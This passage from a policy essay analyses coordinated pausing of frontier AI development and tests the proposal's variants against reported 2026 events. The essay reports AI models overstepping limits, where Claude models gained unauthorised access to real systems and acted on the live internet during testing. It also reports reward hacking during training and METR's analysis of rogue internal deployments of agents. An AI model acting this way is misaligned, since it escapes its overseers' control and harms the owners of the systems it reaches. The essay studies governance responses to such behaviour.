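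Here a dangerous-capability evaluation led OpenAI to pause individually, and it notified everyone the next day. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the higher level, which is a sensible way to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous model.

In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on that test. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. These results led OpenAI to class Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first of the company's models to reach that level.

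In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people doing defensive work. Agence France-Presse reported that the wider rollout began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra, which had not become less capable, rested on the controls around it and on better behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection that may catch the roughly one in 12 that Astra failed to refuse, but OpenAI itself decided whether that rate was acceptable.

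Alaga and Schuett feared that developers who test their own models would find ways to stay below the threshold. OpenAI didn't do that here, and published a result that delayed its product and invited scrutiny. This is some evidence against the fear, but not very strong, because a "Critical" rating also advertises how capable a product is. A company might be less willing to publish a result that was merely embarrassing.

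The restricted release also shows why private deployments are a hard problem. Giving a powerful tool to a few vetted users is probably safer than giving it to everyone, but the public cannot see what those users do with it, which makes public pressure hard to apply.

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. These tests were closer to alignment evaluations than to dangerous-capability evaluations. Outsiders could see that OpenAI did not release the model in October, but not whether its staff went on using it.

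### Anthropic's pauses after its test incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an outside organisation's testing. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off for all of these tests.

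Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By publication, both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still awaiting human review or better monitoring. Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents.

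Anthropic, like OpenAI, learned of serious problems from incidents its evaluations had missed. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It then added tests for the behaviour. Under the voluntary variant, the public has little information about such problems until a company chooses to disclose them.

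Anthropic's August account also included interventions from months earlier. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it had frozen changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks. These were useful precautions, but the public could not encourage or criticise them at the time.

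### Whether rivals followed

The clearest test of a coordinated pause came after OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI publicly disclosed a dangerous capability during its own pause, which gave its rivals a chance to respond. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a week later, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios noted that the two companies might have different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

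Anthropic decided for itself that it did not need to stop, as the voluntary variant allows. It may have been right about its own models, but under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a rival with a similar model should stop first and make that case during the investigation.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused parts of its training for several weeks after the July incidents, so some of that training was probably on hold when it said no pause was required. The partial pause and the statement are compatible, because the statement was about whether its most capable models as a whole needed a pause. But together they show how little outsiders could tell about who was pausing what.

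Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted the investigation that uncovered its own incidents. It might not have checked its records otherwise. Anthropic then paused some work because of what it had found. This is the best evidence from 2026 that public notification can help even without an agreement between developers. But Anthropic was responding to incidents involving its own models, so its pause was an individual one.

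Timing was another obstacle. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed most of its pauses after work had resumed, so a rival that wanted to join would have been too late.

In the same post, Anthropic distinguished between slowing down within one company and slowing down across the field, and described its own actions as slowing down within one company. It also supported a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate. Some executives at rival companies have since backed the idea of slowing down together, which is closer to a pausing agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit called Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

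On this evidence, Alaga and Schuett were right that a developer will often hold back its own model after finding a danger, even when no contract or law requires it. Public pressure may have contributed, but none of the seven cases followed the route they describe, in which outsiders study published results and persuade a company to stop. The companies found the problems themselves and usually paused before they published. Rival companies did not pause in response, so the pauses were not coordinated.

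### How long a soft commitment lasts

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the safety policy it first adopted in 2023. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

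This is strong evidence of how weak a soft commitment can be. Anthropic had made the pledge alone, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. The new condition also removes the pledge in the circumstances that worried Alaga and Schuett most, when rivals are close behind and pausing alone would hurt a developer most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means more than that, Anthropic will rarely meet the condition for pausing.

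A company can defend the change by arguing that a lone pause does little good if less careful rivals overtake it. That is a reasonable argument for coordination, but it also means nobody should rely on one company's promise to stop.

OpenAI's experience was better. It first published its framework in December 2023, and more than two and a half years later it used the framework's Critical level to slow work on Astra. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework. A written threshold can evidently affect a company's behavior, at least when the company chooses to keep it. But OpenAI's commitment concerned its own models. Alaga and Schuett's version of a soft commitment would require a company to pause because of a rival's failure, which neither company had promised to do.

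Amodei has since made a different sort of promise, which depends on what Anthropic believes rather than on the result of a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The AI commentator thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he would recognise that point if it came, or why he would then stop. Competitors and investors would have strong reasons to encourage a more optimistic reading of the evidence.

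### A delay that outsiders cannot verify

In his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei also announced that, as a precaution, Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and main stage of training) from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the American companies are to one another. This delay is in one respect more impressive than the earlier pauses, because no recent embarrassing failure had forced Anthropic to act. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, alongside Amodei's proposals for legislation that would make some restraints compulsory.

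The main complaint is that outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account. One LessWrong reader asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing". The company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to later stages of training as planned. To rule this out, someone would need to see the original schedule and how Anthropic used its computers in the meantime. The outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to check, depending on what it lets them see.

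Another reader thought a false announcement was unlikely because an employee would expose it. Alaga and Schuett relied on the same check in 2023, and it may be good enough for a simple lie, since an employee could easily tell whether pretraining had started in November after all. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic will be ready in January. An employee who thought it was restarting too early could disagree with the company's judgement but would have no public standard to point to.

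## Variant two: a pausing agreement between developers

In the second variant, frontier developers sign a contract that says when each of them must stop. This would supply the standard that was missing from the pauses of 2026. A company that carried on would be breaking a legal promise to its rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge on its own in February, but a company bound by this contract couldn't do that unless the contract had an exit clause.

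### What the developers would sign

Alaga and Schuett sketch the contract only briefly. Each developer agrees to have a third party test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and to notify the other signatories whenever one of its models fails. All signatories then pause the agreed kinds of work until the safety threshold is met, and decide together when to resume. The developers monitor one another, and a company that breaks the contract faces the penalty it specifies. An independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes.

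Outside testing removes one weakness of voluntary pausing, since a company no longer judges its own results. Monitoring the pause itself is harder, because the contract as described gives rivals no right to check whether a company that should have paused is still training. They would depend on leaks, staff who change jobs, and the company's later releases. Alaga and Schuett suggest pressing cloud computing providers to write pauses into their terms of service, so that a developer would lose access to computing power. That would stop a breach instead of punishing it afterwards, but it wouldn't work on a company such as Google that owns its data centres.

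A contract also needs a single danger threshold, or at least thresholds that an arbitrator can compare and verify. Anterola and colleagues found the published thresholds hard to compare and verify. If the wording is vague, a developer facing an expensive pause will dispute it, and arbitration could take longer than the training run. The obvious remedy is a clause requiring developers to pause before they contest the requirement.

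The paper doesn't give a voting rule for the decision to resume. If the vote had to be unanimous, one company could keep all the others waiting, out of caution or because it was behind and wanted time to catch up. With a simple majority, companies whose models had passed their evaluations could outvote the one that knew most about the danger.

### Pausing as a condition of membership

The alternative is for each developer to make a separate agreement with a third party. Alaga and Schuett suggested the Frontier Model Forum, which could write pausing into its terms and conditions. A member would have to tell the Forum whenever one of its models failed an evaluation, and pause when the Forum told it that another member's model had failed. The Forum would not run any evaluations. Alaga and Schuett recommended that the four founding companies let the Forum oversee their evaluations and, most importantly,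 make a pausing commitment a condition of membership.

A membership rule is simpler than a contract among all the developers, because a newcomer accepts the existing terms and nobody has to renegotiate. It also sets out how the warning is passed on. But it covers only members, and a company that dislikes it can leave. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the members are now Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No start-ups belong, nor does SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. A pause by the six members would leave out at least one large American developer and every Chinese one.

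### Whether a company would rather pay

Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement. A signatory might have to stop its own work because of a test of another developer's model, even if the result was a false alarm.

"Coordinated Pausing" also objects that the agreement gives the public no role. It argues that democratic institutions should be involved if these models really do threaten public safety, whereas a contract leaves monitoring and enforcement to the companies. The parties to a contract can also normally agree to change it, so if every signatory wanted to resume work, no outsider could hold them to the pause.

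Their third doubt is that in many countries it is difficult or impossible to force a company to keep a contractual promise, rather than pay for breaking it. A developer could pay the penalty instead of pausing, although Alaga and Schuett expect this to damage its reputation severely.

How large would the penalty have to be? The formula below is a simple illustration and does not come from their paper. Let *G* be what a company gains by continuing, *q* the chance that someone proves the breach, *F* the penalty, and *R* the cost to its reputation if the breach is proven. Keeping the agreement pays when:

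*q*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*

Suppose that continuing is worth $2 billion to a developer, the chance of proving a breach is one in two, and the reputational loss (*R*) is $0.5 billion. Then the penalty (*F*) and the reputational loss must total at least $4 billion, so the penalty must be at least $3.5 billion, well above the $2 billion gain.

The penalty needed depends heavily on the chance of proof. A penalty of about $1.7 billion would be enough if that chance rose to 90%, but it would have to be $7.5 billion if the chance fell to 25%. Better monitoring can therefore replace a large part of the penalty, but this variant leaves monitoring to rivals with no access to one another's computers.

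The gain from cheating is greatest when the agreement is working, because a developer that keeps training while its rivals pause has no competition at the frontier. If this advantage doubled *G* to $4 billion and the other variables kept their original values, the penalty would have to rise to $7.5 billion.

Alaga and Schuett propose large penalties that would grow with a company's revenue. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach and bears no reasonable relation to the loss it caused, so they could reject a figure chosen purely for deterrence.

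There is also a fair chance that no company would ever collect the penalties. Companies have few business reasons to uphold this kind of contract with their competitors. If they disagreed about what a clause meant, pursuing a penalty would draw competition authorities' attention to the whole agreement, so the easiest course for everyone would be to drop the penalties quietly.

Suspending or expelling a member from an industry body looks more workable, because the body is separate from any one company and does not have to prove a financial loss. But in the formula, expulsion works almost entirely through *R*. It would deter a company only if customers, governments or employees cared about membership, and a place in the Forum currently seems very unlikely to be worth billions of dollars. Closer ties between the Forum and its members might change that.

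### Why competition law is an obstacle

Competition law exists to prevent agreements like this one, in which rivals jointly stop making something. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning the court presumes the harm and does not consider the justification.

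An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product, and a coordinated pause fits that description rather well. Output restrictions ordinarily belong to the per se category, along with price fixing and dividing up markets.

How much this matters depends on the variant. The most detailed analysis is Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies American law to each of Alaga and Schuett's four variants.

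| Variant | What connects one company's pause to another's | Risk under US law, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, if each company really decides alone | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A direct promise between competitors | Considerable, with possible per se condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts under which one company's failure stops another's work | In between |
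| Pausing requirement | A legal duty | None for pauses that the law requires |

Voluntary pausing is fairly safe because a Section 1 case needs an agreement, and a company that stops on its own has not made one. Neither has a company that pauses because a statute requires it. Developers that agree with each other to pause can use neither defence. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defectors that would make a pause work are also the evidence that competitors made an agreement.

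Alaga and Schuett hoped that separate agreements with a third party such as the Forum would avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts and did not want to comment on the matter. Felstead's analysis gives limited support to that hope. An independent auditor that applied objective tests, with no discretion, could help developers argue that a court should apply the rule of reason. But under the auditor's contracts, a failure at one company still reduces another's output, and a court could treat that as a coordinated restriction.

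The Forum variation looks weaker still, because its members are the competitors themselves and it would not test anything. Two of the Supreme Court cases that Felstead discusses concerned membership bodies, and the Sherman Act still applied to their rules. One involved the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport. The Court did not apply the per se rule in that case because teams cannot play one another unless they agree on some restrictions. AI developers would struggle to make that argument, since they already sell competing models without any such agreement.

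The other case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, is more worrying for a pause. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". On that reasoning, developers could persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and still lose, because the law does not count avoiding unsafe competition as a benefit to competition.

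A court might still decline to apply the per se rule. Courts sometimes do so for types of arrangement they have little experience of, and they have never had to judge a pause triggered by a dangerous-capability evaluation. Felstead also thinks a court might be more charitable because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. Courts have sometimes judged the ethical rules of professional bodies, like those for doctors and lawyers, under the rule of reason, and *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional ban on building unsafe AI might plausibly qualify for the same treatment. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for that standard of review, not that the ban would survive it. One condition is that the rule must not directly affect output. A general duty to engineer safely could meet this condition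 more easily than an instruction to halt a training run.

European law adds a further difficulty because Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements between companies that restrict competition. If a pausing agreement were void, developers could carry on without paying its penalty, however large. Alaga and Schuett think that even discussing plans to pause could breach the article.

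To reduce the antitrust risk, *Coordinated Pausing* advises developers to commit to the scheme independently, without discussing it with rivals. A developer that reports a dangerous capability should avoid mentioning its own plans to pause or encouraging others to pause. For the United States, the paper also advises that the scheme contain no restrictions on price or output from which the developers stand to profit, and that participants not retaliate against companies that stay out. A developer that followed all of this advice would be close to voluntary pausing again. The warning about retaliation also limits the use of Forum membership as a sanction. If membership became valuable enough for expulsion to hurt, excluding a competitor would start to look like a boycott.

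The federal authorities might not prosecute a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. Investigations are expensive, and Felstead notes that competitors working together is not enough to start one. But state attorneys general can also sue, and so can businesses and individuals, who may claim three times their actual losses. A company's lawyers have to consider all of them, and years of litigation cost a lot even if the company wins.

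Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not working together more on security. This may partly be an excuse for companies that don't want to cooperate. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that members were cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. They had not discussed how to counter it. If six companies hesitate to discuss a threat to their own business, they are unlikely to sign a contract to pause development together.

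### Proposals to change the law

Alaga and Schuett recommended that developers commission a legal opinion and that researchers look into a narrow safe harbour, a defined type of conduct that the law would protect. They pointed to Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which can shield companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under that act, as some did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the government has to sponsor this cooperation, using Section 708 would partly address their complaint about the lack of a public role, but it would also require an administration that wants a pause.

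Another option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which subjects qualifying joint research to the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act would cover joint work on safety tests but probably not a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests an amendment to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. A pause would therefore need a maximum length, which Alaga and Schuett do not set.

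The competition authorities could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until December 2024, when they withdrew them without a replacement. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm, such as those whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers were unlikely to qualify, but the guidelines explained how the agencies would assess an arrangement.

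In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. RAND, the Law Reform Institute and several other organisations asked the agencies to address AI safety or security in it. The agencies could help by stating that they would judge evaluation-triggered pauses under the rule of reason, but they had issued nothing on AI security risks when Just Security published its article in the summer. New guidance also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

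Developers could meanwhile ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it indicates how it would respond to a particular plan. Just Security considers this too slow, because a review often takes months and security problems are urgent. That is a good objection when two companies need to respond to a new threat, but it matters less for a pausing agreement, which developers would write long before they needed it and could submit in draft.

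On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators and a bipartisan pair of representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, the proposal that best fits this variant. The bill is modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. An exemption for sharing information alone would protect the notification in step 3 of the scheme but not the pause that follows. The bill would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI.

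Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address one of six listed kinds of risk. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. It could do so even when the companies had acted in good faith, if the delay was likely to make the risks worse.

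As introduced, the bill would remove most of the American legal obstacle for a contract whose tests matched the list. The list does not name persuasion or deception, which Shevlane and colleagues counted among dangerous capabilities, so a pause over those alone might be unprotected. The word "exclusively" could also cause problems. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a court would be right to deny protection for that. But nearly every pause helps some participant commercially, and an honest company might find it hard to prove that this played no part in its decision. The Just Security article strongly supports the bill, but its authors developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

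### What developers have agreed to so far

No frontier developers are known to have signed a pausing agreement. The closest existing arrangement is the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. Felstead describes it as voluntary and notes that very few details of how it works are public. Members could eventually use it to warn each other that a model had failed, but it does not oblige anyone to act on the warning.

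OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models, showing that rivals can examine one another's work. But a pausing agreement would require testing models before release, and Felstead suggests that the two companies may have tested only public models because of antitrust concerns.

Companies have also made conditional offers to stop. The oldest is in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project is "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" and close to building AGI. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It does not define which projects would qualify, so OpenAI could decide that none do. If OpenAI did act on the clause, the resulting agreement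 with a competitor might breach Section 1.

Anthropic made a more relevant offer in June 2026. In an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that design and build their own successors), it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. It also wanted rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett's contract would have to settle much the same issues.

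"We expect that we would" is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic risked little by writing it while nobody could meet the condition. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that no other company had agreed, and that there was no means of verification, no common threshold and no body with the authority to call a pause. The offer still has some value, because a rival deciding whether to propose a contract now knows that at least one large competitor has publicly accepted the principle. Anthropic planned to hold discussions with other developers and with policymakers. If those discussions produced a firm commitment, the developers would face the full antitrust problem.

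In July, senior people from competing developers signed a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder lists Amodei and other Anthropic founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a pause. They acknowledged that the tools for coordinating across the frontier did not yet exist.

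Pachocki then proposed something closer to the terms of a contract. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could use to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token in a sample the model gives a probability based on what came before. For a sample of *N* tokens:

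log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | preceding tokens)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. If OpenAI's published figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that scores 0.99 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores, which OpenAI measured on code from its own codebase held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people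 can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written chain of thought. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, he asks for an industry standard that specifies a first limit and what developers would have to achieve before crossing it.

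Pachocki's limits would solve one problem with Alaga and Schuett's agreement. Under their contract, one company's failure stops the others, so the companies have to decide which models are similar. Pachocki would instead have each company stop when its own model reached a limit. But the trigger would no longer be evidence of danger. A model could reach the limit and be harmless, or stay well below it and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

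Perplexity is also a doubtful measure to write into a contract. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different training data and test sets, that the score does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. A shared secret test set, scored per character so that different ways of dividing text into tokens did not matter, would help with the first problem but not the other two.

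OpenAI's own perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. They observe that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that does not use the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse and so appear less advanced than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals for slowing development, and would prefer to combine it with other measures. Combining them seems right, and Pachocki's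 wording allows it. A contract that included both a perplexity limit and dangerous-capability evaluations would be harder to evade than one that relied on either alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and hoped the field could agree on common limits. He linked it to the voluntary accord on safety practices that leading American developers signed at the White House in September. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The initial reports did not mention any other developer agreeing to the limits.

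## Variant three: one auditor for several developers

Under a contract between developers, the developers monitor one another, and nobody checks compliance with Pachocki's perplexity limits. In the third variant, an outside party called the mutual auditor does the monitoring. Each participating developer signs a separate agreement with the auditor, and the developers make no direct promises to each other.

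### What the contracts would contain

In the contracts that Alaga and Schuett describe, each developer gives the auditor four powers:

- The auditor may test every frontier model that the developer builds. It writes and updates the evaluations, with input from the developers.
- It may tell the developer to pause when one of the developer's own models fails.
- It may notify the other developers of the failure. They must then pause too, because each has promised to in its own contract.
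- It decides when paused work may resume.

Suppose three companies have signed contracts with the auditor and a model at one of them fails. The auditor tells that company to stop. The company has already agreed that the auditor may warn the others, so the auditor notifies them at once, and they stop under their own contracts. The auditor then investigates with the companies' cooperation, and none of them restarts without the auditor's permission.

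The auditor could also decide which of the rivals' models count as similar, because it will have tested them all. Alaga and Schuett do not assign this job to anyone. The auditor would still need a definition of similarity, but a rival would no longer have to guess from a short warning whether it must stop.

The sketch has no exit terms. If a developer could cancel its contract immediately, it could leave on the day its model failed, so the contract would have to outlast any pause that begins under it. A developer could also break the contract and pay damages, as it could under a pausing agreement.

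### What a shared auditor does better

The clearest benefit of a single auditor is consistency. The same people run the same tests by the same process and apply the same danger and safety thresholds, so a company can't object that a rival's failed model would have passed under the company's own rules. The tests could also be the best available if the auditor updates them often and accepts contributions from other safety researchers.

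Alaga and Schuett expect an outside auditor to be less biased than a developer's own staff, and so more likely to impose a pause when one is necessary. The auditor can also keep the tests secret, since a developer might train a model to pass them without making it safer. To make this harder, Alaga and Schuett suggest private test sets, undisclosed methods and long tests with people involved at several stages.

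Secret testing has become more practical since 2023. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry group MLCommons administers privately, with spare questions held in reserve. Three Google DeepMind researchers have also written about testing in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. They expect this to matter most for tests of hacking ability and tests by government bodies.

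Alaga and Schuett write that access to the models would let the auditor check compliance "at least to some extent". But an auditor that can only send questions to a model cannot tell whether the company is training another one. It also cannot be sure that the company will release the version it tested. OpenAI, for example, released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that had been tested.

Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to deal with the risk that the released model differs from the one the auditor tested. The auditor could give both versions the same secret questions and compare the answers. It could also compute a hash of the tested model (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and have the company that supplies the computers check it against the released model. Developers often update models after release, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests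 after significant changes.

### Too much power, or too little

A pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would let a single body impose one, especially if that body had to make subjective judgements. They think developers might accept the risk if they trusted the auditor, found the evaluations objective enough and saw their main competitors sign too, though "even this might not be enough".

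"Coordinated Pausing" expects that whoever permits resumption will need discretion. Developers would prefer a mechanical rule, and so would their antitrust lawyers, because Felstead's argument for leniency towards an auditor assumes that the auditor has no discretion. Starting pauses by a fixed rule and using judgement only to end them might be a reasonable compromise, but it would not remove the legal risk, because the decision to resume affects output just as much as the decision to pause.

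The auditor's powers might also be too weak. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a model could be so dangerous that halting its training would not be enough, or that avoiding a repeat might require a fundamentally different way of building AI.

A related gap concerns models that a company uses internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk of "rogue deployments" at four developers. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become harder to shut down within months.

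Alaga and Schuett's list of paused activities includes releasing a model to the public but does not mention internal use. Their investigation step would contain the failed model, but a rival could arguably keep using a similar one internally. To address the risk METR describes, the contracts would have to give the auditor authority over internal use too.

### When the tests are dangerous

Because evaluators try to get a model to do something harmful, Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They worry that an irresponsible auditor could increase the risk the scheme is meant to reduce.

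Anthropic's incidents during outside testing in 2026, one of them at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest that an auditor can cause harm without being especially irresponsible. A mutual auditor would run tests like these on every leading developer's models, so it would need to contain them at least as well as the developers do.

The auditor would also be an attractive target for thieves, since it would have access to several companies' unreleased models. Alaga and Schuett think auditors are unlikely to match the top developers' security. As a partial solution, auditors could examine a model's weights (its parameters) in rooms cut off from any network.

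METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, according to *Novedades*, the Spanish version of its news page. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed the organisation's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that people are already trying to break into its systems.

### Why the authors call it the "sweet spot"

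Alaga and Schuett find this variant particularly promising and place it close to the "sweet spot" between desirability and feasibility. It is more desirable than the first two variants because an independent auditor does the testing and supervises the pause, and more feasible than a legal duty because it doesn't require legislation. They wanted people inside and outside the companies to campaign for it, and governments to raise it with company executives and at the global AI safety summit then being planned.

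The argument about desirability is fairly convincing, but the argument about feasibility is weaker. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement, yet they rated a mutual auditor about as feasible as such an agreement. The auditor's contract contains the same unwelcome promise to stop when a rival's model fails, and it also takes away the developer's vote on when to resume.

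In return, a developer gets uniform tests, somewhat less antitrust exposure and a neutral body to handle its secrets. These advantages might persuade a company that already wants coordinated pauses and is looking for a workable way to arrange them, but they are unlikely to persuade one that doesn't want such pauses.

### Several auditors instead of one

Developers might fail to agree on a single auditor, so Alaga and Schuett offer a variation in which each chooses its own. Some might hire specialists such as METR or Apollo Research. Others might hire large accounting firms such as KPMG or Deloitte, which would subcontract the technical work. If any auditor found a failure, it would inform either the other auditors or the other developers, and all the developers would pause.

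Using several auditors instead of one takes less negotiation, and different auditors may find different dangers. But they would use different tests and struggle to agree on one danger threshold. Suppose one auditor fails any model that completes half of its hacking tasks, and another uses harder tasks but fails only models that complete four-fifths. Nobody can tell from those figures which auditor is stricter. To find out, someone would have to run both sets of tests on the same models.

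*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), may help a little. MINT Research reports that the paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels". A rival could use a common scale like this to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. But two auditors working at the same level could still disagree about how much hacking ability is too much.

Developers could also abuse the variation. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. It could pick an unusually strict auditor and let its own model fail, so that the leading developers would have to pause.

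One defence would be to require a second auditor to confirm the failure before rivals pause. This would also reduce honest false alarms. However, a second auditor reluctant to upset its clients could block a necessary pause.

### Auditors that compete to be lenient

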